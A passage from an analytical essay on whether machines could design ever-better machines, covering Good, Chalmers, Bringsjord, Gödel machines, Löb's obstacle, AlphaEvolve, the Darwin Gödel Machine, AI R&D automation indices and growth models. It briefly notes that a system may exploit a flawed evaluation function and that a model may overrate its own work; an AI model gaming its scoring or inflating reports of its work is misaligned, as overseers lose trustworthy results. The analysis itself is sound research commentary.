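A shortage of resources might prevent a system from using an ability, or it might mean that the system never had the ability. Chalmers says in a footnote that the line between the two is blurry. This hardly matters for his argument, which sets aside anything that stops systems from using their abilities, but it matters more for predicting whether an explosion will happen.

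In their essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments may be slow however intelligent the experimenter is. To run on faster chips, a machine would need a hardware laboratory and might have to wait for silicon crystals to grow. They suggest that the machine might find quicker experiments that give the same information. This is plausible for some experiments, but nobody can say in advance how many. They also note that if the first such machine needs a world-class supercomputer, people might build hundreds more in a couple of years, but not a million.

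In his reply to critics, Chalmers retells an argument of the same form about teaching, suggested by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to be a better teacher than any who now exists. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers doubts that ordinary training could produce a superteacher, or that the pupils of a teacher who is 10% better would themselves teach 10% better. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns.

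Machines differ from pupils in a way that supports Good's argument. A teacher has to work with the brain a pupil already has, while an engineer can change any part of the next machine. But the inference alone does not establish this fact about engineering.

### One machine against a thousand engineers

The inference also compares the machine with "humans", and it matters how many. Suppose 1,000 engineers build an AI system by solving 1,000 problems, each in a different speciality. Each engineer can solve 100 of the problems, including the one in their own speciality. The machine can solve 900, so by this count it is nine times as capable as any one engineer. But together the engineers can solve all 1,000. If the design requires a solution to every problem, the machine couldn't have designed even itself.

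Running a thousand copies of the machine would not help, because they would all get stuck on the same 100 problems. Copies help when the machine has the skill but not enough time, as with a programmer who could write all the code for a project but would need a century to do it.

However, if the machine has its own blueprint, it already has all 1,000 solutions. To design something better than itself, it only has to improve one of the 900 it understands without spoiling the rest. So a machine can be capable of unaided design even if it is a worse designer than the team that built it. Good's comparison with humans is therefore not the only way to argue that a machine can design a better one.

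On this easier route, the engineers can improve the same 900 solutions as the machine, and the other 100 as well, so the machine adds little unless it is faster or cheaper. If it is much faster, the 900 solutions will soon be excellent, and progress will then depend on the 100 that still need people.

### Whether anything can make something greater than itself

Some people doubt that a machine could design a better machine because they think a product can't surpass its source. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the paper that introduced his test, Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because people don't see all the consequences of their instructions at once. He also asked how anyone could be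 sure that their own original work had not grown from what others had taught them.

If Lovelace's remark means that a machine can't do anything its programmer couldn't do, it is false. By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, and strong chess programs now beat their authors. The remark could also mean that everything a machine does follows from its program and its input. This is true of ordinary computers, but it doesn't limit what they can design. For example, a program a few lines long can compute the millionth digit of pi, and its author need not know that digit.

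Evolution is another counterexample, since it produced intelligent animals without being intelligent. Chalmers counts it only as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, because he reserves "creation" for a more direct process.

These examples refute the general principle that nothing can make something greater than itself, but they don't show that machines are capable of repeatable design. Evolution works without a designer. Deep Blue played better chess than the people who built it, but it couldn't have written a chess program.

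### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann thought the principle was true of simple machines but false of sufficiently complicated ones. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his remarks from the 1940s. He noted that a machine tool makes parts simpler than itself, while living things have had descendants more complicated than they were. He concluded that machines below a "critical size" can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines that are equally or more complicated, and the process can become "explosive". By "complication" he meant the difficulty of what a machine can do, not the number of its parts.

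He also showed how a machine could cross the threshold. It has three devices and a tape that holds a description:

- A builds whatever machine the tape describes, from a supply of parts.
- B copies the tape.
- C switches on A, then B, and puts the copied tape into the new machine.

If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine builds a copy of itself that can also build copies. If the tape also describes another device, D, the machine builds A, B, C and D. The offspring then has everything its parent has, plus D, and can still reproduce.

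A machine can therefore build something more complicated than itself, and this is even fairly simple in principle. But it needs a design for D. In living things, the design comes from random changes that natural selection keeps or discards. In Good's argument, the machine has to come up with the design itself, and von Neumann's construction doesn't show that it can.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for language models, which may need to form and use a sufficiently complete description of themselves before they can keep improving without outside help. They present this as a hypothesis and see only partial signs of the ability in current models. Yampolskiy raises a related worry that a machine might need to be well above the human level to understand itself, since people can read their own DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

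The computer scientist Igor Aleksander made a stronger claim, that designing a superhuman intelligence requires complete knowledge of oneself. Chalmers answers that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, so the designer need not understand its own mind. This seems right, since the people who built language models knew little about how their own brains produce language. A designer can improve on a language model by working on the code that trains it, which is much shorter and easier to read than the billions of numbers that training produces.

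### Bringsjord's argument from computability

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thinks an intelligence explosion is mathematically impossible. His argument, in Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), is roughly this:

1. Computing machines fall into classes according to what they can compute, and each class has a ceiling.
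2. No machine can create a machine of a higher class. If it could, it could use the new machine to get past its own ceiling.
3. An AI system is a computing machine, so its successors can never belong to a higher class.
4. Within a class, a new machine can only be faster.
5. Speed is not intelligence. Nobody thinks less of Aristotle's logic because it may have taken him a month.
6. So machines can't design more and more intelligent machines.

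Turing proved that no ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a computer could write a program that solved this problem, it could solve the problem itself by running that program. So step 2 is correct for machines that create only programs.

Chalmers objects that greater intelligence doesn't require a higher class. If human brains are in the same class as ordinary computers, that class includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of it. A program that makes random legal chess moves is also in the same class as one that beats the world champion, and both can run on the same laptop.

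Bringsjord doesn't think success at chess matches human intelligence, because a fixed method could in principle solve the game completely, while nobody knows such a method for creative work. But even if chess is a poor test of intelligence, the comparison shows that programs in one class can differ enormously in ability. Bringsjord would have to show that creative ability is an exception.

Step 4 is also misleading, because programs in the same class can use better or worse methods. According to a well-known story, a teacher told Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and answered 5,050 at once. His classmates could have got the same answer with 99 additions. Gauss was faster only because he had found a better method, which is what people mean by calling him clever. On harder problems, a better method can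 take a minute where a worse one would take more than a lifetime.

Chalmers adds that the theorem doesn't cover machines that can manipulate the physical world. If nature contains processes that no ordinary computer can imitate, a computer controlling a laboratory might build a device that uses them.

### Proving that a successor is better

A designer also needs some way to tell whether a new design is an improvement, and the strictest way is to prove it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is worth making:

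1. The programmer gives it an ordinary program for solving problems, a measure of success such as total future reward, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its environment.
2. A second part of the program, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making one now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

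Leaving the code alone would let the search continue and perhaps find something better. A proof therefore has to show that changing the code now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the changes globally optimal.

The disadvantage is that the program must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Some true statements can't be proved from the program's axioms, as Gödel's theorem implies, and some proofs that do exist are too long for it to find. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks that people can't do much without a proof either. The history of AI suggests that they can. Researchers learned that the transformer outperformed earlier designs by training some and comparing the results, without a proof. Chalmers is also cautious about Gödel machines, because attempts to build them lag far behind the theory.

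Another obstacle arises if the successor also relies on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, and asks how the original can trust them. Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The difficulty is as follows:

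1. The machine can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee.
2. The guarantee would be a proof from T that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then it is safe.
3. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P.
4. So T could provide the guarantee only if it proved every action safe, including blowing up the laboratory.

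The machine therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one with weaker axioms, if T is strong enough to prove them reliable, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch some basic results in which agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome preserve their properties over time. The obstacle is also about trust more than ability. A machine could build a better successor without a guarantee that it could trust that successor, though the result might be bad by the first machine's own goals.

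### Testing in place of proof

Most engineers test their designs instead of proving that they will work. Suppose the present machine solves 600 out of 1,000 new problems and its proposed successor solves 650. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The tester doesn't need to understand how either machine works, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The tester can also keep the old version and go back to it after a mistake. Some changes can make the machine worse as long as the improvements outweigh them.

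According to Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who build self-improving programs have made this choice. One such program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites the software around a language model and tests each version on programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can determine in every case whether a change is an improvement. But a tester only needs to be right often enough about the changes that come up.

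Zhang and colleagues see the reliance on outside tests as a limitation. When models criticize and revise their own answers without such tests, they usually stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. But human designers also depend on outside tests, and giving up wind tunnels would not make an aircraft engineer better. Who makes the tests matters more, because if people have to write harder ones for every generation of machines, the machines are still only assisting.

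Tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a machine makes no serious mistake in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million decisions. It might also behave differently outside the tests. These are good reasons to want proofs about safety, even if tests are enough to show that a machine has become more capable.

Design ability is especially slow to test, because finding out which of two machines is the better designer requires having each design a machine and then testing the results. Another program that Zhang and colleagues describe, the Huxley Gödel Machine, is meant to shorten this process by estimating how well a version's descendants will do. Judging versions only by their own test scores could favour good problem-solvers that design badly, and a chain of improvements might then stop.

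### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh thinks that those who argue for a singularity confuse being able to do a task with being able to improve one's ability to do it. Humans, for example, can get better at a particular task much more easily than they can get better at learning in general. Similarly, a system that learns to prove theorems need not be able to improve the algorithm by which it learned.

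Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in all domains, including AI research, so it will improve intelligence if that is possible. But he admits that this possibility is still speculative, and says this objection is probably the strongest of the six in Walsh's paper.

The reply works only for a machine that meets Good's definition. A system could surpass people at mathematics, law and medicine and still be a mediocre AI researcher. Walsh is right that success at other tasks doesn't show that a system can design machines unaided.

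However, improving a learning algorithm is also a task that people do for a living, and they can often measure the result as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. A machine can practise it like any other task. If the machine finds a better way to train AI researchers, it can use that method to train its successor. So in AI design, unlike in theorem-proving, doing the task well is closely connected to improving the ability to do it.

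A system might become very good at tuning speech recognizers without being able to improve systems that tune them. Zhang and colleagues use Yampolskiy's classification to distinguish weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, which also improves the method of improving. They say that no system in use has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

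### Whether skill at AI design would be enough

If design is what matters, Good could replace "all the intellectual activities" in his definition with design alone. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in a passage Vinding quotes, expect the feedback to begin with an AI that has a "better-than-human capacity for AI design". The five-step inference would work just as well for such a machine because its steps concern only design, but it would still require equal resources and a comparison with the whole team.

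This premise is weaker than Good's but still demanding. Loosemore and Goertzel point out in their IEET essay that a machine intelligent enough to be a general household servant might not be able to work in an AI laboratory. That work requires programming, mathematics, imagination and a sense of which ideas are worth trying. A machine that could do only the programming would leave the decisions to people, as Intel's computers do.

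The conclusion also becomes weaker, because people might still be better at everything except designing AI. But a machine that can design AI can also build systems for other subjects, as human engineers do when they build a system to predict the shapes of proteins. It doesn't need to be good at chemistry to design a system that is, but it does need some way to tell good chemistry from bad, which may require a laboratory or human experts. Its advantage would therefore spread quickly to subjects where results are easy to check, and more slowly to others.

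Vinding's objection is that human software engineers may not be the main obstacle to progress. Even if they were, and a million times as many agents took over their work, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit progress instead. He therefore thinks the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

This is a serious objection to rapid growth but a weaker one to unaided design. When a successor differs from its designer only in software, nobody has to build a factory to produce it. The designer needs computers to train and run it, but the ones it already uses may be enough. A shortage of chips would limit how many designs the machine could try and how large its successors could be, but the machine could still find a better design among those it tried.

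## How much AI research AI systems now do

AI systems have contributed to AI research for about a decade. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites work from 2016 that used AI to find better ways to train neural networks, and work from 2022 that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices. He counts both as recursive self-improvement because his definition includes cases where people do almost all the work. But in these cases AI only assisted researchers, and an intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better AI designers without people. So for each result, it matters whether people or AI chose the problem, wrote the tests and judged the outcome.

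### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write better and better versions of a program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process, which is roughly this:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which is code that scores each new version.
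2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes. A fast Gemini model produces many suggestions, and a slower but more capable one produces occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the changes and runs the evaluation function. It can start with cheap tests, so that only promising versions reach the expensive ones.
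5. It stores the new version with its score and goes back to step 2.

One of the problems was to multiply two four-by-four matrices with as few multiplications as possible. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard search program, and after AlphaEvolve had changed it over 15 rounds, the program found a method that takes 48. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

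Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists improvements to the company's own AI infrastructure:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
- A change to a circuit for multiplying matrices removed unnecessary bits, and Google's engineers included it in a forthcoming AI chip.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

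AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it has helped to train its own successor, but the gain is small. If making the code 23% faster saved only 1% of the training time, that code took up only about 5% of the total, and no speedup of it could have saved more than that. It would take about 69 savings of 1% to halve the training time. Faster training does not by itself make a model more intelligent, though a developer can use the time saved to train it for longer.

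People contribute more than the list of steps suggests. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to state their problems, because they often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing the first results. If the evaluation function contains a mistake, AlphaEvolve may find a program that exploits the mistake instead of solving the problem.

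While AlphaEvolve runs, it can revise some of the instructions it gives its language models, but the models, the search procedure and the function that evaluates the models' output all stay fixed. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, so each new Gemini should make it more useful. However, people still have to train the new Gemini. AlphaEvolve also can't work on problems that require manual experiments.

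By May 2026, Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also helped them find better rules for choosing which data a computer keeps in fast memory, which took two days instead of the months people had previously needed. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These results all count as assistance because people chose the problems and defined success, though AlphaEvolve often came up with the ideas that solved the problems.

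### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites this software, including the parts it uses for rewriting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built it as follows:

1. The process starts with a single, deliberately simple agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files.
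2. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
3. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature, and adds that feature to its code. The result is a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming problems, then on 50 more if it passes. The best agents face another 140.
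5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, which took about two weeks. The first agent solved 20% of the problems and the best one solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made modest improvements to themselves that nobody had suggested. They had added a tool that could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and had begun to make several attempts at each problem and use a language model to choose the best.

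The language model had probably seen some SWE-bench problems in training, but that can't easily explain the rise, because the same model powered both the first agent and the best one. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during its run, the first agent solved 19% of the problems and the best one 59.5%. Improvements found on SWE-bench doubled the score on Polyglot to 28.9%, but improvements found on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench only from 20% to 24.5%.

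The most important result for Good's argument comes from comparing the full system with a version in which the first agent made all the changes. In that version, the agent's offspring could become better programmers, but they never made changes themselves. Scores rose at first and soon levelled off. In the full system, where improved agents made further improvements, scores rose for longer and ended higher. This suggests that the improved agents were also better designers, which is what repeatable design requires. Another version, which kept no archive and always modified its latest agent, did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

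Repeatable design was easier to achieve here than it would be in general, because the agents' test problems and their redesign of themselves were both programming tasks. An agent that got better at solving the test problems was likely to get better at redesigning itself.

The language model never changed. Better software can help a model use its abilities, but only up to a point. People wrote the tests and the procedure for choosing parent agents, and the agents could not alter either. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

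A system that could also retrain its language model would have more room to improve, but it would risk what researchers call model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that when each generation of models learns partly from text that earlier models wrote, the output can become less varied and the models can get worse. To avoid this, a designer would need good data from outside or a reliable way to check the data the system produced.

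### Anthropic's automation index

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are individual systems, so their results don't show how much of a laboratory's everyday research is done by AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that tries to measure this, using Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL). Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe the scale.

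| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from start to finish | Give a general instruction and supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, but none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any time.

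Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. A model may overrate work that it or a similar model did. Records can also miss part of what people contribute. A researcher who thinks of five experiments on the way to work and rejects four may leave a record only of the fifth, which Claude then carries out. These problems affect the 26% figure more than the rise, because they were presumably present in February too. Even if the true figure for August were half as high, Claude's share would have grown more than tenfold in six months.

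In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast.

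This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

Work at AL4 is still assistance, despite the word "leads", because a person decides what to do and checks how it goes. Designing a model without human help would require AL5 at every step, from the first idea to the finished model.

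### Tasks with a known answer

Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 they made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast.

The starting code helps explain why this speedup was so much larger than AlphaEvolve's, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Code that can run 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with, whereas Google's engineers had strong reasons to make Gemini's training efficient long before AlphaEvolve existed. The task is good evidence that Anthropic's models have become much better at this kind of engineering, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast. The improved code would also still train the same small model, not a more intelligent one.

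Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on a different skill, reproducing published results. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns everything, and checks whether it gets the same results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic calls this skill a prerequisite for original research, but it is still some way from original research because the paper already provides the question and the answer.

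Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks like these may not reflect how much research companies have automated. One measure they propose instead is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. This share should rise if AI systems are replacing researchers, but it also rises when a company keeps all its researchers and trains a bigger model.

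### OpenAI's research intern

In the post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and the company says "people still set our research priorities".

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours. That figure excludes failures, so if agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they did fewer than 40% of them without help. Agents that need help with most long tasks can still be useful, particularly if a company can run thousands of copies, but each intervention takes some of a researcher's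 time.

This is also assistance by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Such a system would come closer to designing AI without human help.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims cannot be checked against each other, because Anthropic reports a share of work, OpenAI reports a task length, and each company chose its own tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on an American database of occupations. The companies could use the list to describe their work in the same terms, but someone would still have to measure how well AI systems do each task.

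### Research questions without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to original research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have learnt the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the questions.

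Two papers are very little evidence. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so a human team might also have failed twice. The original authors may have preferred their own approach to the problem, and newer models have come out since.

Even so, the study tests whether agents can judge their own research, which the more impressive results don't. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine receive a score after every attempt, so they can make hundreds of bad guesses and keep the few good ones. The agents in this study had to decide which experiments would answer the question and when the answer was good enough. Landgrebe and Smith would expect machines to struggle with this part of research. Two failures fit their view but don't show that the difficulty is permanent.

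The agents showed that they could do research engineering unaided, but not that they could design a more intelligent system unaided. They failed to produce research that the experts accepted, and neither task was to design such a system.

### Whether AI has sped up AI research

If AI systems do so much of the work, AI should be improving faster. Anthropic looked for this speedup, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI.

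This is compatible with the index. Suppose the 26% of the work that Claude leads takes a tenth as long as it used to, the 64% on which it collaborates takes 70% as long, and the remaining 10% takes the same time as before. The total is then about 57% of the original time, so research is about 1.7 times as fast. That would be a large acceleration, but less than a doubling. Waiting for computers to finish experiments would reduce it further.

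The finding therefore leaves open the possibility that AI has made progress 20% or 50% faster. A speedup of that size would be hard to detect, because companies have also been buying more computers and hiring more researchers. The acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024 doesn't help settle the question. It began almost two years before February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, so AI-led research is very unlikely to have started it.

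Asking researchers how much AI helps them is also unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an institute that tests AI systems, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this criticism of a report that Anthropic published in February 2026, covering models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR also objects that the report's argument leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

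None of the evidence includes a system that designed and trained, without people, a language model more capable than itself.

| Evidence | Who measured it | What people supplied | Design capacity shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Google DeepMind | The problem, a first program and the evaluation function | Assistance |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its developers | The language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing parents | Repeatable design, but only of the software around a fixed model |
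| Automation index | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Direction or supervision | Assistance |
| Training-code task | Anthropic | The code and the goal of making it faster | Assistance |
| Research intern | OpenAI | Priorities, and help with more than half of the successful longer tasks | Assistance |
| Unpublished research questions | Kirgis and colleagues, with the papers' authors as judges | The questions | Assistance, with the engineering unaided |

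The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to what Good described. Its developers say that such a system could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but they left this out because it would have required a lot of computation and made the system much more complicated. A new agent needs only a few changed lines of code and a round of tests, but a new language model may need months of training in a data centre before anyone knows whether it is better.

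## Whether the four assumptions imply an explosion

The four assumptions do not imply an explosion. Suppose that the best human team scores 95 on some scale of skill at designing AI, and that it builds a machine that scores 100. This machine designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the chain is intelligent on the performance reading, surpasses people and designs a better machine. But the gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, so no machine reaches 120. (On another scale the gains might look steady, but the machines would still never match a possible design that scores 121 on this one.)

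Now suppose every gain is 10, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The waiting times of 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to two years, so the scores pass every finite level before the end of year two. The machine that scores 200 arrives about 17 hours before then.

The same four assumptions hold in both cases. To get an explosion, Good also needs the growth premise that each round of redesign brings large enough gains, soon enough, for progress to accelerate.

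Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where it counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. It would take 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years, and ten months if it doubled every month. So exponential growth might be enough for Good's conclusion, but only with a short doubling time.

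### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's version of the growth premise is the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers three ways in which it could fail:

- Intelligence might have an upper limit.
- Returns might diminish. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.
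- Intelligence might not go with design ability.

The percentages in his example multiply to a total gain of only about 21%, however many generations follow.

He also points out that the thesis need only hold for one type of system and for the first 100 generations, as long as 100 steps were enough to reach superintelligence. A hundred steps of 10% each would multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times. This limited thesis is much more modest than "always", but 100 generations is still a long run without diminishing returns.

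Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says that a relatively small difference in design capacity led Turing to design a computer and the average person to design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that Turing's systems may have had no design capacity at all. These objections seem right, and if Turing's systems couldn't design anything, they didn't complete even one turn of the loop.

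The thesis also covers only the size of the gains, not their timing. For the timing, Chalmers adds the premise that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also combines the thesis with a speed explosion, in which successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. If each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years, unless physical limits prevented it.

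### Bostrom's model

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates the effort that goes into improving AI from the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad gives his model as

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If both double, intelligence keeps rising at the same speed.

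Suppose that a system does its own design work and that its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to I, which gives exponential growth. Bostrom's faster scenario assumes that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, so it falls as intelligence rises. Dividing optimization power by 1/I multiplies it by I, so intelligence then increases at a rate proportional to I².

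According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's scenario takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting level, and it would become infinite at month 18. These figures follow if people contribute a constant effort, c, and the system adds an effort equal to I. The rate of change is then (c + I) × I. Human effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months, so c = ln 2/18 per month. Starting from the moment when the system contributes as much as the people do, the time it takes to multiply its intelligence by M is

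(ln 2 − ln(1 + 1/M)) / c

which is about 7.5 months when M is 2 and just under 18 months when M is 1,000. As M goes to infinity, the time approaches exactly 18 months.

The argument therefore depends on whether recalcitrance falls like this. Bostrom appeals to history to argue that it does. If the capacity of computer systems doubled every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad replies that rapid growth in hardware capacity doesn't mean intelligence grew as quickly, and that the effort to improve hardware rose enormously.

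Bostrom also suggests specific ways recalcitrance might be low. Researchers could quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain, train a system on something like the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough for an explosion. Larger collections of text have helped language models a great deal since Bostrom wrote, but developers also spent far more on computation, so the models' improvement is not evidence that progress got easier. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that a system might begin to improve rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these two suggestions only restate the hope of an explosion.

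### The standard growth equation

Most recent models use a more flexible equation. Let A be some measure of the capability of AI systems. Then

rate of change of A = k × Aʳ

where k is a constant and r determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. To double, A has to grow by its own size, which takes a time proportional to A/Aʳ, or A¹⁻ʳ. So each time A doubles, the time to the next doubling is multiplied by 2¹⁻ʳ. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

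| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | Quadratic |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | Passes every finite level within 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Passes every finite level within 2 years |

When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. The curve is then a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote, or singularity.

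In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity. People who use the equation mostly expect it to stop matching reality before then. It can still be a good model for a while, and hyperbolic growth is so fast that capability may increase enormously even in a short time.

### Research labour and ideas that become harder to find

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of technological progress that many later models of AI research build on. In Ord's notation it is

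rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher;
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only about 1.6;
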